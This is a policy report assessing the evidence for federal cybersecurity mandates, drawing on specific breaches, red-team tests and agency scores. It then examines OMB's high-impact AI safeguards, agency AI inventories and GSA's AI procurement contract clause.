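Individual breaches are better evidence than the totals, because investigators can work out whether a mandate covered the route the attackers took. But known breaches are a biased sample, since an attack that a safeguard stopped rarely makes the news.

The breach of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which became public in 2015, is the best example of how following a mandate could have helped. Hackers widely believed to be working for China used a contractor's stolen login to get in, and stole background-check records on about 21.5 million people. A 2004 presidential directive and a 2011 OMB memorandum already required agencies to use smart cards for login, but OPM had not enforced this on its major applications. Its inspector general had also warned that 11 of its 47 major systems had no valid authorization.

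House investigators concluded in 2016 that basic required safeguards could have prevented the theft or greatly reduced it. Requiring smart cards at login would have made the stolen password useless on its own, although it would not have removed malicious software the hackers had already installed. After the breach, the White House ordered a 30-day "sprint", and the share of civilian agency users with strong login rose from 42% to 72% within weeks. Agencies could evidently have moved much faster on the requirement, which was by then 11 years old.

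The SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, is harder to blame on missed deadlines. Russian spies hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a program for managing networks, so agencies that updated promptly installed the code too. OMB already required agencies to manage risks from suppliers, but in December 2020 GAO found that none of the 23 large civilian agencies had fully adopted the practices it checked. Even so, those practices might not have caught the code, because the update came from the real supplier and carried its digital signature.

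CISA later told Senator Ron Wyden that a more ordinary safeguard, a firewall blocking Orion servers from connecting out to the internet, would have neutralized the malicious code. It said some organizations had avoided further harm this way. NIST's catalog already included this kind of blocking for moderate- and high-impact systems, but it was one control among hundreds, and few people were paying attention to it.

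In 2023, hackers based in China read email at the State and Commerce departments by impersonating Microsoft users, according to GAO. They had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to forge the digital tokens that show a user has logged in. Multifactor login could not stop them because they never had to log in, and no other setting under the agencies' control would have kept them out. Microsoft's service had been through review under FedRAMP, the mandate most relevant to the company's own security.

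Logging helped end the intrusion. State noticed it before Microsoft did, because the department had paid for detailed mailbox logs and set up an alert for unusual access. Yet State was not among the three large agencies that met OMB's final deadline that August for the logging mandate as a whole.

This intrusion also shows how much the official statistics can leave out. Agencies decide which of their incidents count as major, and neither State nor Commerce is on OMB's list of 11 major incidents for fiscal 2023. OMB also reported no incidents that year in the three highest severity categories.

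The Treasury breach of late 2024 began at another supplier, BeyondTrust. Chinese state-sponsored hackers compromised a key for its remote-support software and used it to reach Treasury workstations and some unclassified documents, according to MeriTalk's *Tracking Federal Cybersecurity Highlights From 2025* (2025). Greig reported that the workstations included those used by Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy.

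CISA's patching order came too late to help, because CISA added a BeyondTrust flaw to its list on December 19, 11 days after the company had told Treasury about the break-in. Rules on how agencies supervise suppliers also applied, but there isn't enough public information to tell how well Treasury had followed them. A zero trust design could have limited which machines BeyondTrust's tool could reach. Blocking the tool completely would have been hard, because support staff needed it to control other people's computers.

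The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee cited SolarWinds and the Microsoft intrusion as evidence that federal security law urgently needed reform. The two cases support stricter rules for suppliers more than they support stricter deadlines for agencies. In all four breaches, including OPM's, the attackers started with access obtained from or through a private company.

### What caused the major incidents of 2023

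The 11 major incidents that agencies did report for fiscal 2023 are a broader sample. OMB's descriptions give the following causes:

| Cause | Incidents | Agencies affected |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that had no patch yet (a "zero-day") | 3 | Energy, Health and Human Services, OPM |
| Ransomware | 3 | Justice (two), Health and Human Services |
| Staff or vendor error, or a departing employee | 3 | Treasury, Interior, Consumer Financial Protection Bureau |
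| A known flaw that nobody had patched | 1 | Transportation |
| Phishing | 1 | Treasury |

The Transportation breach, which exposed data on 237,000 people, is the only incident where a patching deadline would clearly have been relevant. OMB doesn't name the flaw, so it is unclear whether a CISA deadline had passed. Patching could also have stopped some of the ransomware attacks, but OMB doesn't explain how the attackers got in.

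The Treasury phishing case is a rare public example of defenses limiting an attack. A foreign government's hackers stole the login of an employee in the inspector general's office and had access to the account for about 15 hours. According to OMB, the hackers could not reach any information because the department had several layers of defense. Zero trust is supposed to limit attacks in this way, but the case involved a single account, and the description appears to come from Treasury itself.

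### The breaches of 2026

Federal agencies have suffered many more breaches in 2026. Greig lists outages or data breaches at the departments of Defense, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture and at the federal bankruptcy courts. In November, hackers got into some systems at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. Investigators had found no evidence that the hackers reached its main databases.

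In the same month, the FBI was reportedly investigating a breach of the national database that police use to check for warrants. It was unclear when or how the intruders got in, or whether they had altered any records (Stevenson, 2026, *Cyberattacks disrupt US Government systems as FBI probes suspected breach*). The CIA breach did not affect classified systems, according to a person familiar with it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*).

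These breaches can't yet be used to judge the mandates, because the public doesn't know how most of the attackers got in. Some of the victims were also outside CISA's authority. The courts belong to a different branch of government, and many military and intelligence systems are exempt. A count of federal breaches in 2026 would therefore include victims that didn't have to follow CISA's orders.

Hackers broke into Homeland Security's own network for sharing sensitive information with other governments and companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Hackers breached DHS information-sharing network, people familiar say*). GAO is reviewing this and other incidents, and is expected to report that the department was late in telling Congress (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents*). FISMA gives agencies seven days to notify Congress of a major incident,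 so GAO's findings could at least show whether the department met that deadline.

Officials still tend to answer questions about security by describing their efforts. At a House hearing on December 1, a week after the FinCEN breach became public, officials from four financial regulators mentioned new technology chiefs, audits that had "gone well" and plans to spend more (FedScoop, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, 2026). These may all be useful, but none of them shows that the regulators' systems are now harder to break into.

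### Tests by friendly attackers

A red-team exercise, in which a friendly team imitates real attackers, gives more direct evidence on that question. In 2024, CISA published a detailed account of one it had carried out the year before against an unnamed civilian agency.

The team first got in through an unpatched web server. It told its contacts at the agency about the flaw, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch and did not properly investigate the server. The team couldn't get from there to the agency's Windows network because it lacked the right passwords, so it sent phishing emails, one of which worked. The team then found poorly protected administrator passwords, took control of the whole Windows network and used the agency's connections to reach an outside organization. Nobody at the agency noticed for about five months.

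CISA's patching order would not have kept the team out, because CISA added the web server flaw to its list in February 2023, after the team had used it. A patch had been available since October. The 2026 order would probably have required the agency to fix the flaw within three days, even before CISA listed it, because the flaw was on a public server and gave attackers control of the software. The agency would still have needed strong passwords and better monitoring to stop the phishing attack.

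This example covers only one agency and predates OMB's 2024 zero trust deadline. CISA also assesses agencies' most important systems, called high value assets. In fiscal 2023, 37 of these assessments found 349 weaknesses, or 9.4 per assessment, about the same as the year before. Poor patching was the most common weakness, as it had been every year since 2021. These systems still had patching problems almost two years after CISA began setting deadlines for fixing exploited flaws. However, CISA may have assessed different systems each year, and a count of weaknesses does not measure their severity.

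Some inspectors general run their own tests. *Management Alert*, from the National Archives' inspector general, concerns vulnerabilities found through internal penetration testing during the agency's fiscal 2026 FISMA audit. If more inspectors general ran such tests, Congress could compare agencies' yearly grades with how easily testers broke in.

A successful test can also go out of date. Kathy Hsu argues in FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) that a completed assessment can't show whether an agency's current defenses and response procedures will work together. She wants agencies and critical infrastructure operators to use shared criteria for exercises. Shared criteria would also make results easier to compare between agencies, which is difficult when every team chooses its own methods.

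### Whether better scores mean fewer incidents

OMB once suggested that the mandates made agencies safer. In its fiscal 2019 report, quoted by Security Magazine, it said the fall in incidents was "correlated" with improving security programs. From 2017 to 2019, the number of agencies that OMB rated as "managing risk" rose each year while incidents fell. The correlation between the two is about −0.99, but it rests on only three data points. OMB also cautioned that the decline did not mean the threat had lessened.

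In fiscal 2023, OMB's average score for the 23 large civilian agencies rose by 6% to 87 out of 100, and the number scoring above 90 rose from one to 12. But reported incidents also rose, by almost 10%, and the number of large agencies that inspectors general rated effective stayed at eight. Higher scores coincided with fewer incidents in 2019 and more in 2023, so the totals don't show whether the mandates made agencies safer or less safe.

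No academic study appears to have tested whether agencies with better FISMA grades suffer fewer breaches. The closest is probably by Min-Seok Pang and Hüseyin Tanriverdi, who compared federal agencies' incident reports with their technology spending. They found that agencies spending a larger share on new systems, rather than on maintaining old ones, reported fewer incidents. This fits with the difficulty many agencies have had in securing old systems, but it is little help in judging the mandates. The study also includes only incidents that agencies detected and reported.

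Agency size would also distort a study of FISMA grades. Large departments have lower grades than small agencies and probably attract more attacks, so lower grades would go with more breaches even if the grades had nothing to do with security. A researcher would need to compare agencies of similar size with similarly valuable data, and there are only about 24 large agencies.

### How strong the evidence is for each mandate

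The mandates fall into three groups according to the best evidence available for each.

| Best available evidence | Mandates | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Less exposure to attack | Email and web security rules (BOD 18-01) | Outside companies' counts of public records, and government scans |
| Less exposure to attack | Orders to fix flaws found by scans or used by attackers | Homeland Security's scans and CISA's data, with some outside checks |
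| More security activity | Attack-detection software, logging, zero trust tasks, Microsoft 365 settings, CDM | Counts of what agencies installed or finished, and surveys |
| No measured effect on security | FISMA's security programs, FedRAMP | Grades, authorizations and review times |

The email rules rank first because outsiders could check the results. The patching orders rank second because most of the figures come from the department that issued them.

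The evidence for the second group mostly concerns the work agencies did. CDM belongs here because GAO based its favorable judgment largely on agencies' opinions, not on scans. CISA could probably move the Microsoft 365 order into the first group using data it already has, since its tool records each setting. A count of the accounts attackers could still reach through outdated login methods would be far more useful than the all-or-nothing count of agencies that Starks reported.

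FISMA and FedRAMP may well have improved security, but they are hard to evaluate because they cover so much. An agency's FISMA program includes hundreds of controls, and a FedRAMP review affects each cloud service differently. It is easier to test whether a single required setting fixed a specific weakness than whether twenty years of security plans prevented a breach.

### A comparison that could settle it

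CISA could learn much more by giving agencies different deadlines. If it wanted to require a new set of cloud settings, for example, it could group about 100 agencies by size, randomly split each group in half, and give one half three months to comply and the other half nine. Any consistent difference between the halves from the third month to the ninth would probably be due to the requirement.

To measure a mandate's effect on security, researchers would have to compare agencies by the deadline they received, whether or not they met it. Comparing agencies that complied with those that did not might show only that well-run agencies are both more punctual and more secure. For the same reason, it is hard to learn much from the agencies that have already missed deadlines.

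Counting breaches would not work well because major ones are too rare. Eight agencies reported a major incident in fiscal 2023. At that rate, about four agencies in a group of 50 would have one in a year. If an order halved the risk, the expected number would fall to two, but the group under the order would still have at least as many affected agencies as a similar group without it about a quarter of the time, by chance. A six-month comparison would be even less reliable.

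Scans and red-team exercises would give clearer results. Suppose CISA tested 20 agencies from each half, using the same methods and testers who didn't know which deadline each agency had. If the testers broke into 18 agencies with the later deadline but only 10 with the earlier one, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. CISA already assesses dozens of important systems a year, so it could plausibly run an experiment of this size, though full red-team exercises take more time and CISA has lost many of its staff.

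The main objection to staggered deadlines is that some agencies would stay exposed for longer. That is a good reason not to delay an urgent patch, but a much weaker one for large changes that many agencies finish late anyway. CISA could also keep the schedule secret so that attackers couldn't tell which agencies had later deadlines. It could give the first group more help than it can now, because its staff wouldn't have to support all 100 agencies at once.

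## Requirements on agencies that use AI

Federal rules on agencies' use of AI began by requiring agencies to list what they were using. OMB later required safeguards for uses that could seriously affect people, and told agencies to stop any such use that lacked them by April 3, 2026. Agencies decide for themselves which uses need the safeguards, and they report their own compliance.

### From an inventory to required safeguards

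In December 2020, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set principles for federal AI and required agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their "use cases". A use case is a job an agency gives to AI, such as translating letters or flagging suspicious tax returns. Congress wrote the inventory requirement into law in December 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act.

The Biden administration added safeguards for two kinds of AI in March 2024 through an OMB memorandum, M-24-10. The think tank New America describes both kinds in *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. "Safety-impacting" AI could affect things such as human life or critical infrastructure, and included software for detecting contraband in suitcases. "Rights-impacting" AI could affect civil rights, privacy or access to public services. From December 2024, agencies had to apply minimum safeguards to both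 kinds and stop using any system they could not bring into compliance, according to the law and policy site Just Security. OMB could allow more time, and FedScoop reported that it gave Homeland Security short extensions for five uses of AI.

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but M-24-10 stayed in force until April 3, when OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memorandum puts much more emphasis on adopting AI quickly, but it kept most of M-24-10's structure, including the safeguards, a list of uses presumed to be risky, and a date for stopping uses that fall short. The main change was to merge the two categories into one, "high-impact AI". Agencies also got another year to comply. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing.

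Agencies have to follow more than these memoranda. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 AI requirements in laws, executive orders and OMB guidance as of July 2025. A typical agency faces far fewer, because the total includes tasks for a single body, such as the National Science Foundation's scholarship program. GAO had already made 35 recommendations about AI requirements to 19 agencies in December 2023, and by July 2025 the agencies had carried out four.

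### Who decides that a use is high-impact

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The full definition also covers effects on access to jobs, credit and government services, and on critical infrastructure and valuable government assets. A use can qualify even if a person reviews the output before the agency acts on it.

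OMB presumes 15 kinds of AI use to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. An agency official can overturn the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use doesn't meet the definition. The chief AI officer can reverse that decision, and OMB can ask to see the explanation, but nobody outside the agency has to approve the decision.

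The presumption is weaker than it looks because it applies only to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, and whether a tool meets that test is usually the point in dispute. An official who thinks a tool merely informs a decision could conclude that the presumption does not apply.

The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the safeguards.

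### The seven safeguards

The table lists M-25-21's minimum practices and shows what each might involve for a tool that flags benefit applications as possible fraud.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Fraud tool |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test the AI against expected real-world results and plan for the risks | Run it on old applications that investigators have already resolved |
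| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, costs and likely effects on the public | Estimate how many honest applicants it would delay |
| Ongoing monitoring | Keep testing, and have people periodically review the results | Check whether wrong flags become more common |
| Training | Train staff to interpret this particular tool | Teach them that a flag isn't proof |
| Human oversight | Make people accountable, with a fail-safe where practicable | Keep paying until a person has reviewed the case |
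| Appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Extend the existing benefits appeal |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | Put a contact address on decision letters |

If the agency bought the tool and can't see inside it, staff can test it by submitting sample cases and observing the outputs.

The impact assessment takes the most work. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. This acceptance resembles an authorization to operate but does not replace one, so an agency may need both signatures for the same tool.

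M-25-21 requires an agency to have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", but it sets no minimum accuracy. The agency decides what level is appropriate.

### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

Pilot programs are exempt from the safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Where possible, people must be able to choose whether to take part. The agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable.

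For other high-impact uses, the chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, for example because months of further testing would keep a useful warning system out of service. The officer can also waive a safeguard under a much looser test, if meeting it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year.

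Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver and each determination about whether a use is high-impact, including the reasons. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gives detailed instructions for publishing waivers, but it lists no separate inventory field for explaining why a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. Some agencies have given a reason anyway.

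By April 3, 2026, agencies had to document that each high-impact use had the required safeguards. They had to "safely discontinue" any use that did not. M-25-21 sets no penalty for an agency that continues such a use, and it assigns nobody outside the agency to confirm that the use has stopped.

The public can see little of the underlying work. The inventory has nine questions about risk for each deployed high-impact use, and seven of them are multiple choice. An agency can therefore report that it tested a tool without saying how it tested it or what it found.

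### What agencies had done by the deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has more high-impact AI uses than any other agency, answered all nine questions for the 90 it had deployed. Some of these help staff review colonoscopies and breast exams. The department moved four other uses back to development or retired them, so they no longer needed the safeguards. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short.

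Other agencies had gaps. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but according to its inventory, nobody had completed the independent review and the monitoring procedures were still in progress. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for its two high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency's only deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. Under M-25-21, an agency that has not met the requirements for a high-impact use must get a waiver or stop using the AI, but FedScoop does not report that NASA or the EPA did either.

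Waivers were rare. In one of the few, the Energy Department waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department's inventory also labeled the tool "not high-impact", and if that was correct, the tool needed no waiver.

The Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, and Transportation had posted no update and did not respond to FedScoop. They may have done some of the work without publishing it, and Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. But agencies had known the date for a year, and Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024.

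### Homeland Security's late update

Homeland Security published the update to its AI inventory in July, more than three months late. The update lists over 50 high-impact uses and fills in most of the missing answers, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that it also deletes some.

Customs and Border Protection stopped classifying a mobile identity tool for travelers as high-impact. It gave no reason and deleted its published answers about safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot" and deleted its answers too. ICE's answers had all read "in-progress", so the public lost little information, but pilot status exempted the tool from the safeguards if it met the conditions for a pilot.

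Some changes made the inventory more accurate. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, though it said an appeal process was "not applicable". ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025. The previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

ICE also retired "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely noncitizens were to evade detection while their cases were pending. The order may have worked as intended here, but the department did not give a reason.

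No similar follow-up appears to exist for the other four departments.

### How the label decides the burden

In its April inventory, the Energy Department changed the label on two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Microsoft's Copilot assistant and Copilot Studio, from high-impact to not high-impact. Because of this change, M-25-21 no longer required any of the seven safeguards it had required for each use.

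The new label may well be right, because staff probably use Copilot mostly for tasks such as drafting and summarizing documents, which OMB treats as common enough for agencies to report as a group. But staff could also use it to help make decisions about safety, and the department did not answer FedScoop's questions about the change.

Agencies apply the high-impact label at very different rates. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports two high-impact uses among nearly 450 at Health and Human Services. The share was 23% at Homeland Security, 36% at Justice and 59% at Veterans Affairs. The agencies do different work, but it is surprising that a health department has so few uses that significantly affect people's health or safety.

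Across government, 12% of AI uses were high-impact in 2025, while about 16% were rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Part of the drop came from NASA, which reported 425 uses. Most were for research, and only one was high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be nearly 14%.

Agencies also listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact but decided were not, so they overturned the presumption in at least about a fifth of the cases where they recorded it. Their usual reason was that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. FedScoop reported that Homeland Security gave this reason for ELITE, a Palantir tool, saying its outputs are "limited to normalized address data".

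Health and Human Services gave a similar reason for a tool that processes reports about the safety of children released from its care. The department said the tool only extracts facts from the reports and checks whether they are complete. A similar tool in its 2024 inventory also recommended which reports to handle first, but the 2025 entry doesn't mention this. If the current tool doesn't make such recommendations, the department has a better case for the new label. Even then, staff might respond too late if the tool misses the most alarming sentence in a report.

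### The personnel office's advice on hiring

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that several uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact, including drafting job announcements, screening résumés and checking files before a job offer. OPM reasons in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) that the justification for the decision comes from an official who independently reviews the evidence, not from the AI.

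Under OPM's conditions for résumé screening, the AI must point to the documents behind its summary, and the official must review the whole application and use it to justify the decision. If officials simply approve what the AI suggests, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. The agency must also document its conclusion for each use. M-25-21 prevails if it conflicts with OPM's conditions.

OPM wanted agencies to be less cautious. In a blog post, *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, it said that they were reading the high-impact standard too strictly and that federal hiring takes 87 days on average. The administration's goal is 80 days.

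Anex-Ries called the memo a generally positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. But FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports his objection that a tool can strongly influence who gets a job and still escape the safeguards. He also noted, as OPM's memo does, that the high-impact label does not ban a tool.

OPM's test is reasonable in principle, but agencies will be under pressure not to meet it. For example, an official might need 15 minutes to read an application in full and three minutes to read an AI summary. With 1,000 applicants, relying on the summaries would save 200 hours, but the official would no longer review each application in full. AI can legitimately save some time by finding the right page. But the larger the saving, the more likely the official is basing the decision on the summary.

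ICE labeled its résumé screening tool high-impact, then retired it about a month before OPM's advice came out. Under that advice, another agency could use a similar tool without the M-25-21 safeguards if its officials reviewed each application properly.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggested asking whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That would be much easier to answer than whether the AI is a principal basis for the decision. But a rule based on it would also cover many harmless tools, such as a search engine that finds an applicant's file, so OMB would probably need lighter safeguards for those.

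### What the inventories count and what they miss

The 2025 inventories list 3,611 uses of AI, about 70% more than the 2,133 that ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives for 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase at 105% because it uses a lower 2024 count of 1,757.

Neither percentage measures how much more AI the government uses. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it began reporting research projects, and without NASA the increase would be about 50%. The total also includes projects still in development, pilots, and retired uses, which make up about 9%. It leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. A chatbot for 10,000 employees and a small experiment can each count as one use.

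The entries often lack detail. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) says the descriptions are typically one sentence long and don't give enough context to understand how an agency uses the AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* adds that some offices are unsure what to report. Some entries also lack a permanent identifier, so a researcher can't tell whether an agency has ended a use or just renamed it.

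Some agencies went years without publishing an inventory of their AI uses. The Small Business Administration released its first on March 12, 2026, more than five years after the original executive order, according to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*. From 2021 to 2023, officials believed they had nothing to report, but they had not asked staff outside the technology office. The agency had been using AI since 2021 to look for fraud in pandemic loans. In 2024, it compiled a list of 21 uses but never published it. Officials could not tell GAO why, because the staff responsible had left and nobody had documented the decisions.

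The agency agreed to write procedures for the inventory, as GAO recommended. A bill in the U.S. Congress (2026) would give the agency 45 days from enactment to submit a plan for writing them.

The Internal Revenue Service published its inventory, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found problems in 62 of the entries in the agency's internal version, which had 126 active uses in June 2025. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit. The IRS had also left out tools that help build criminal cases, as well as AI that the company ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities. Officials responsible for the ID.me contract said they hadn't known the service used AI.

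In 2024 the IRS began checking each entry for quality, but it suspended these reviews in early 2025 after staff cuts. Its AI officials told GAO that they would rather receive a partial entry than none. That is sensible for a small team, but an incomplete entry makes it harder to judge whether a use is high-impact.

### Who checks the entries

Each agency's chief AI officer maintains the inventory, usually by compiling what offices report about the AI they use. OMB checks the submissions against its list of required fields, which can reveal missing answers but not necessarily false ones. The person who reviews an agency's impact assessment also works for that agency. FISMA requires inspectors general to evaluate agencies' security programs every year, but M-25-21 does not require them to evaluate AI inventories or impact assessments.

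Outside checks have therefore been occasional. In 2023, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of 20 agencies. It separately recommended that Homeland Security verify the accuracy of its entries, and it still lists that recommendation as open.

The most direct test of M-25-21 so far appears to be an inspection by the Agriculture Department's inspector general, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). The inspectors checked seven of the memorandum's requirements and found that the department had met four by appointing a chief AI officer and publishing a compliance plan, a strategy and an inventory. It had not updated its technology policies, written a policy on generative AI or put the safeguards for high-impact AI in place by April 3.

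The inspectors also picked eight uses that looked potentially high-impact and asked how the department had classified them. The department had not performed or documented the required reviews, so nobody can check its classifications. Because of how the inspectors chose the eight uses, the sample can't be used to estimate how often the department misclassifies its AI.

The department's 2024 inventory listed 82 AI uses in operation. The inspectors could not verify that the list was complete because it relied entirely on what staff reported once a year. They also found that 73 of the 82 had gone into operation without an authorization to operate. By contrast, large civilian agencies had authorized about 96% of their systems in fiscal 2022, though the figures aren't fully comparable because one system can support several AI uses. The inspector general blamed the department for putting AI adoption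 ahead of security and governance.

The department agreed with all four recommendations. It planned to add an AI checklist to technology purchases by the end of June 2026, require an impact assessment form for every AI use by the end of September, and finish updating its policies and authorization process by the end of December.

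## Requirements on companies that sell AI to the government

An agency often can't carry out OMB's safeguards for high-impact AI without help from the company that built the system, because only the company knows how it trained and tested the model. OMB can't order the company to share that information, so the agency has to require it in the contract.

### How a contract clause works as a mandate

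Suppose an agency hires a software company for a tool that drafts replies to people claiming benefits. The tool uses a language model from an AI developer, and the model runs in a third company's data center. The agency has a contract only with the software company. To stop the developer from training new models on claimants' letters, the agency can add a clause to that contract barring the software company from allowing it. The clause can also include a "flowdown", which requires the software company to put the same ban in its contracts with the developer and the data center company.

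If the software company breaks the clause, the agency can usually refuse to pay for work that falls short or end the contract for cause. But the agency has to learn of a violation first, and be able to manage without the tool. It also has to rely on the software company to enforce the ban against the developer.

The government can also exclude a supplier without relying on a contract clause. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that a federal appeals court backed the Defense Department's removal of the AI company Anthropic from its supply chain, based on a broad reading of a supply chain security law.

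### What OMB wants in the contracts

OMB issued M-25-22 in April 2025, on the same day as its memorandum on how agencies use AI. M-25-22 tells agencies to write contracts that stop companies from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without the agency's consent. The contracts should make it practical to change suppliers and let the agency keep testing the AI once it is in use. M-25-22 also tells agencies to buy American AI where they can.

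In December 2025, OMB added requirements for large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. The requirements carry out a July 2025 executive order against buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas". Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reports that agencies had to start adding contract terms on models' truthfulness and ideological neutrality from March 11, 2026.

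GSA has written a standard AI clause, numbered 552.239-7001, for its own contracts. The clause can reach many agencies because GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of preapproved suppliers that other agencies order from. President Trump also told agencies in 2025 to move more of their buying to GSA.

### From the March draft to the October clause

GSA published its first draft of the clause on March 6, 2026, and planned to add it to the catalog's contracts in an update that spring. After companies asked for more time, GSA extended the comment period and dropped the clause from the update, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). GSA published a rewritten draft on June 17.

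GSA released the final text of the clause in late September in an update to its memorandum RGO-2026-01. It adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its published regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to use it in new contracts from October 19. They can also add it to existing contracts.

The table compares the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with the final clause. Details of the final clause come from Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

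| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | All contracts for AI capabilities | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| AI the contractor uses internally | Contractor must disclose all AI used on the contract within 30 days of award | Generally not covered |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including foreign components | Limits on foreign control, which contractors need not pass on for fully open models or open-source components |
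| Political neutrality | Contractor must make "commercial efforts" to follow "Unbiased AI Principles" | Contractor must make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspending the AI | Until the company fixes the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's share of removal costs after termination for cause | All reasonable costs, if it broke the neutrality principles | Up to 25% of the affected order |

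The final clause covers much less AI than the draft did. Conventional programs that score benefit claims for fraud or analyze breast scans would probably fall outside it because neither task requires an LLM, though both uses can be high-impact under OMB's policy.

The exemption for internal use leaves another gap. A consulting firm might put agency records through its own chatbot to write a report. If the agency never uses the chatbot, the clause generally doesn't apply unless the contracting officer says otherwise. The March draft would have required the firm to disclose the chatbot.

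The final clause is broader than the June draft in one area. It expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features, while the draft exempted LLMs built into common products such as word processors. These tools may be the AI products that federal employees use most.

### Data, model changes and proof of compliance

Under the March draft, the government would own everything its staff put into an AI system and nearly everything the system produced. Companies could use this data only for the contracted work, could not use it for training, and would have to delete it afterward and certify in writing that they had done so. The June draft kept government ownership and the ban on training.

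The final clause defines "government usage context" as records that reveal how the government works or what it is doing out of public view. For example, a log might show that one fraud office asked a chatbot 4,000 questions about the same company in a week. Anyone who saw the log could guess that the company was under investigation without reading any of the answers.

The clause also covers model replacements. The March draft required a contractor to make a reasonable effort to let the agency try a new model alongside the old one before the switch, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) notes that the final clause also combines notice of model changes with access to the new model and the buyer's own tests. An agency could use the time to run several hundred old cases through both models and compare the answers.

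If a change makes a model noticeably more biased, less truthful or less restrained by its safeguards, the contractor must tell the government within seven days. In the March draft, the seven days started when the contractor identified the problem, so a contractor that tested its models less would have had less to report.

Contractors mainly use documents to show that they comply: contracts with subcontractors, statements from those subcontractors, and vetting records. Contractors must also report their own material violations within 72 hours. The government can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, which are a stronger check, but these tests can't readily show whether a developer has trained a new model on an agency's data.

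### Which objections GSA accepted

Companies got most of the changes they wanted in the rule's scope and definitions. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether, but GSA went ahead with it.

GSA first backed away from the ban on foreign AI in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Instead, contractors would have to "maximize" their use of models from companies incorporated in the United States and free of foreign control. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected that the rule could exclude open-source AI, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

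The final clause only partly meets that objection. It makes an exception for fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights (the numbers a model learns in training), code and data. Many popular "open" models come with only the weights, so they don't qualify. The distinction has a security rationale, because outsiders can examine how a fully open model was made. However, an agency that runs an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't have to send any data to the developer.

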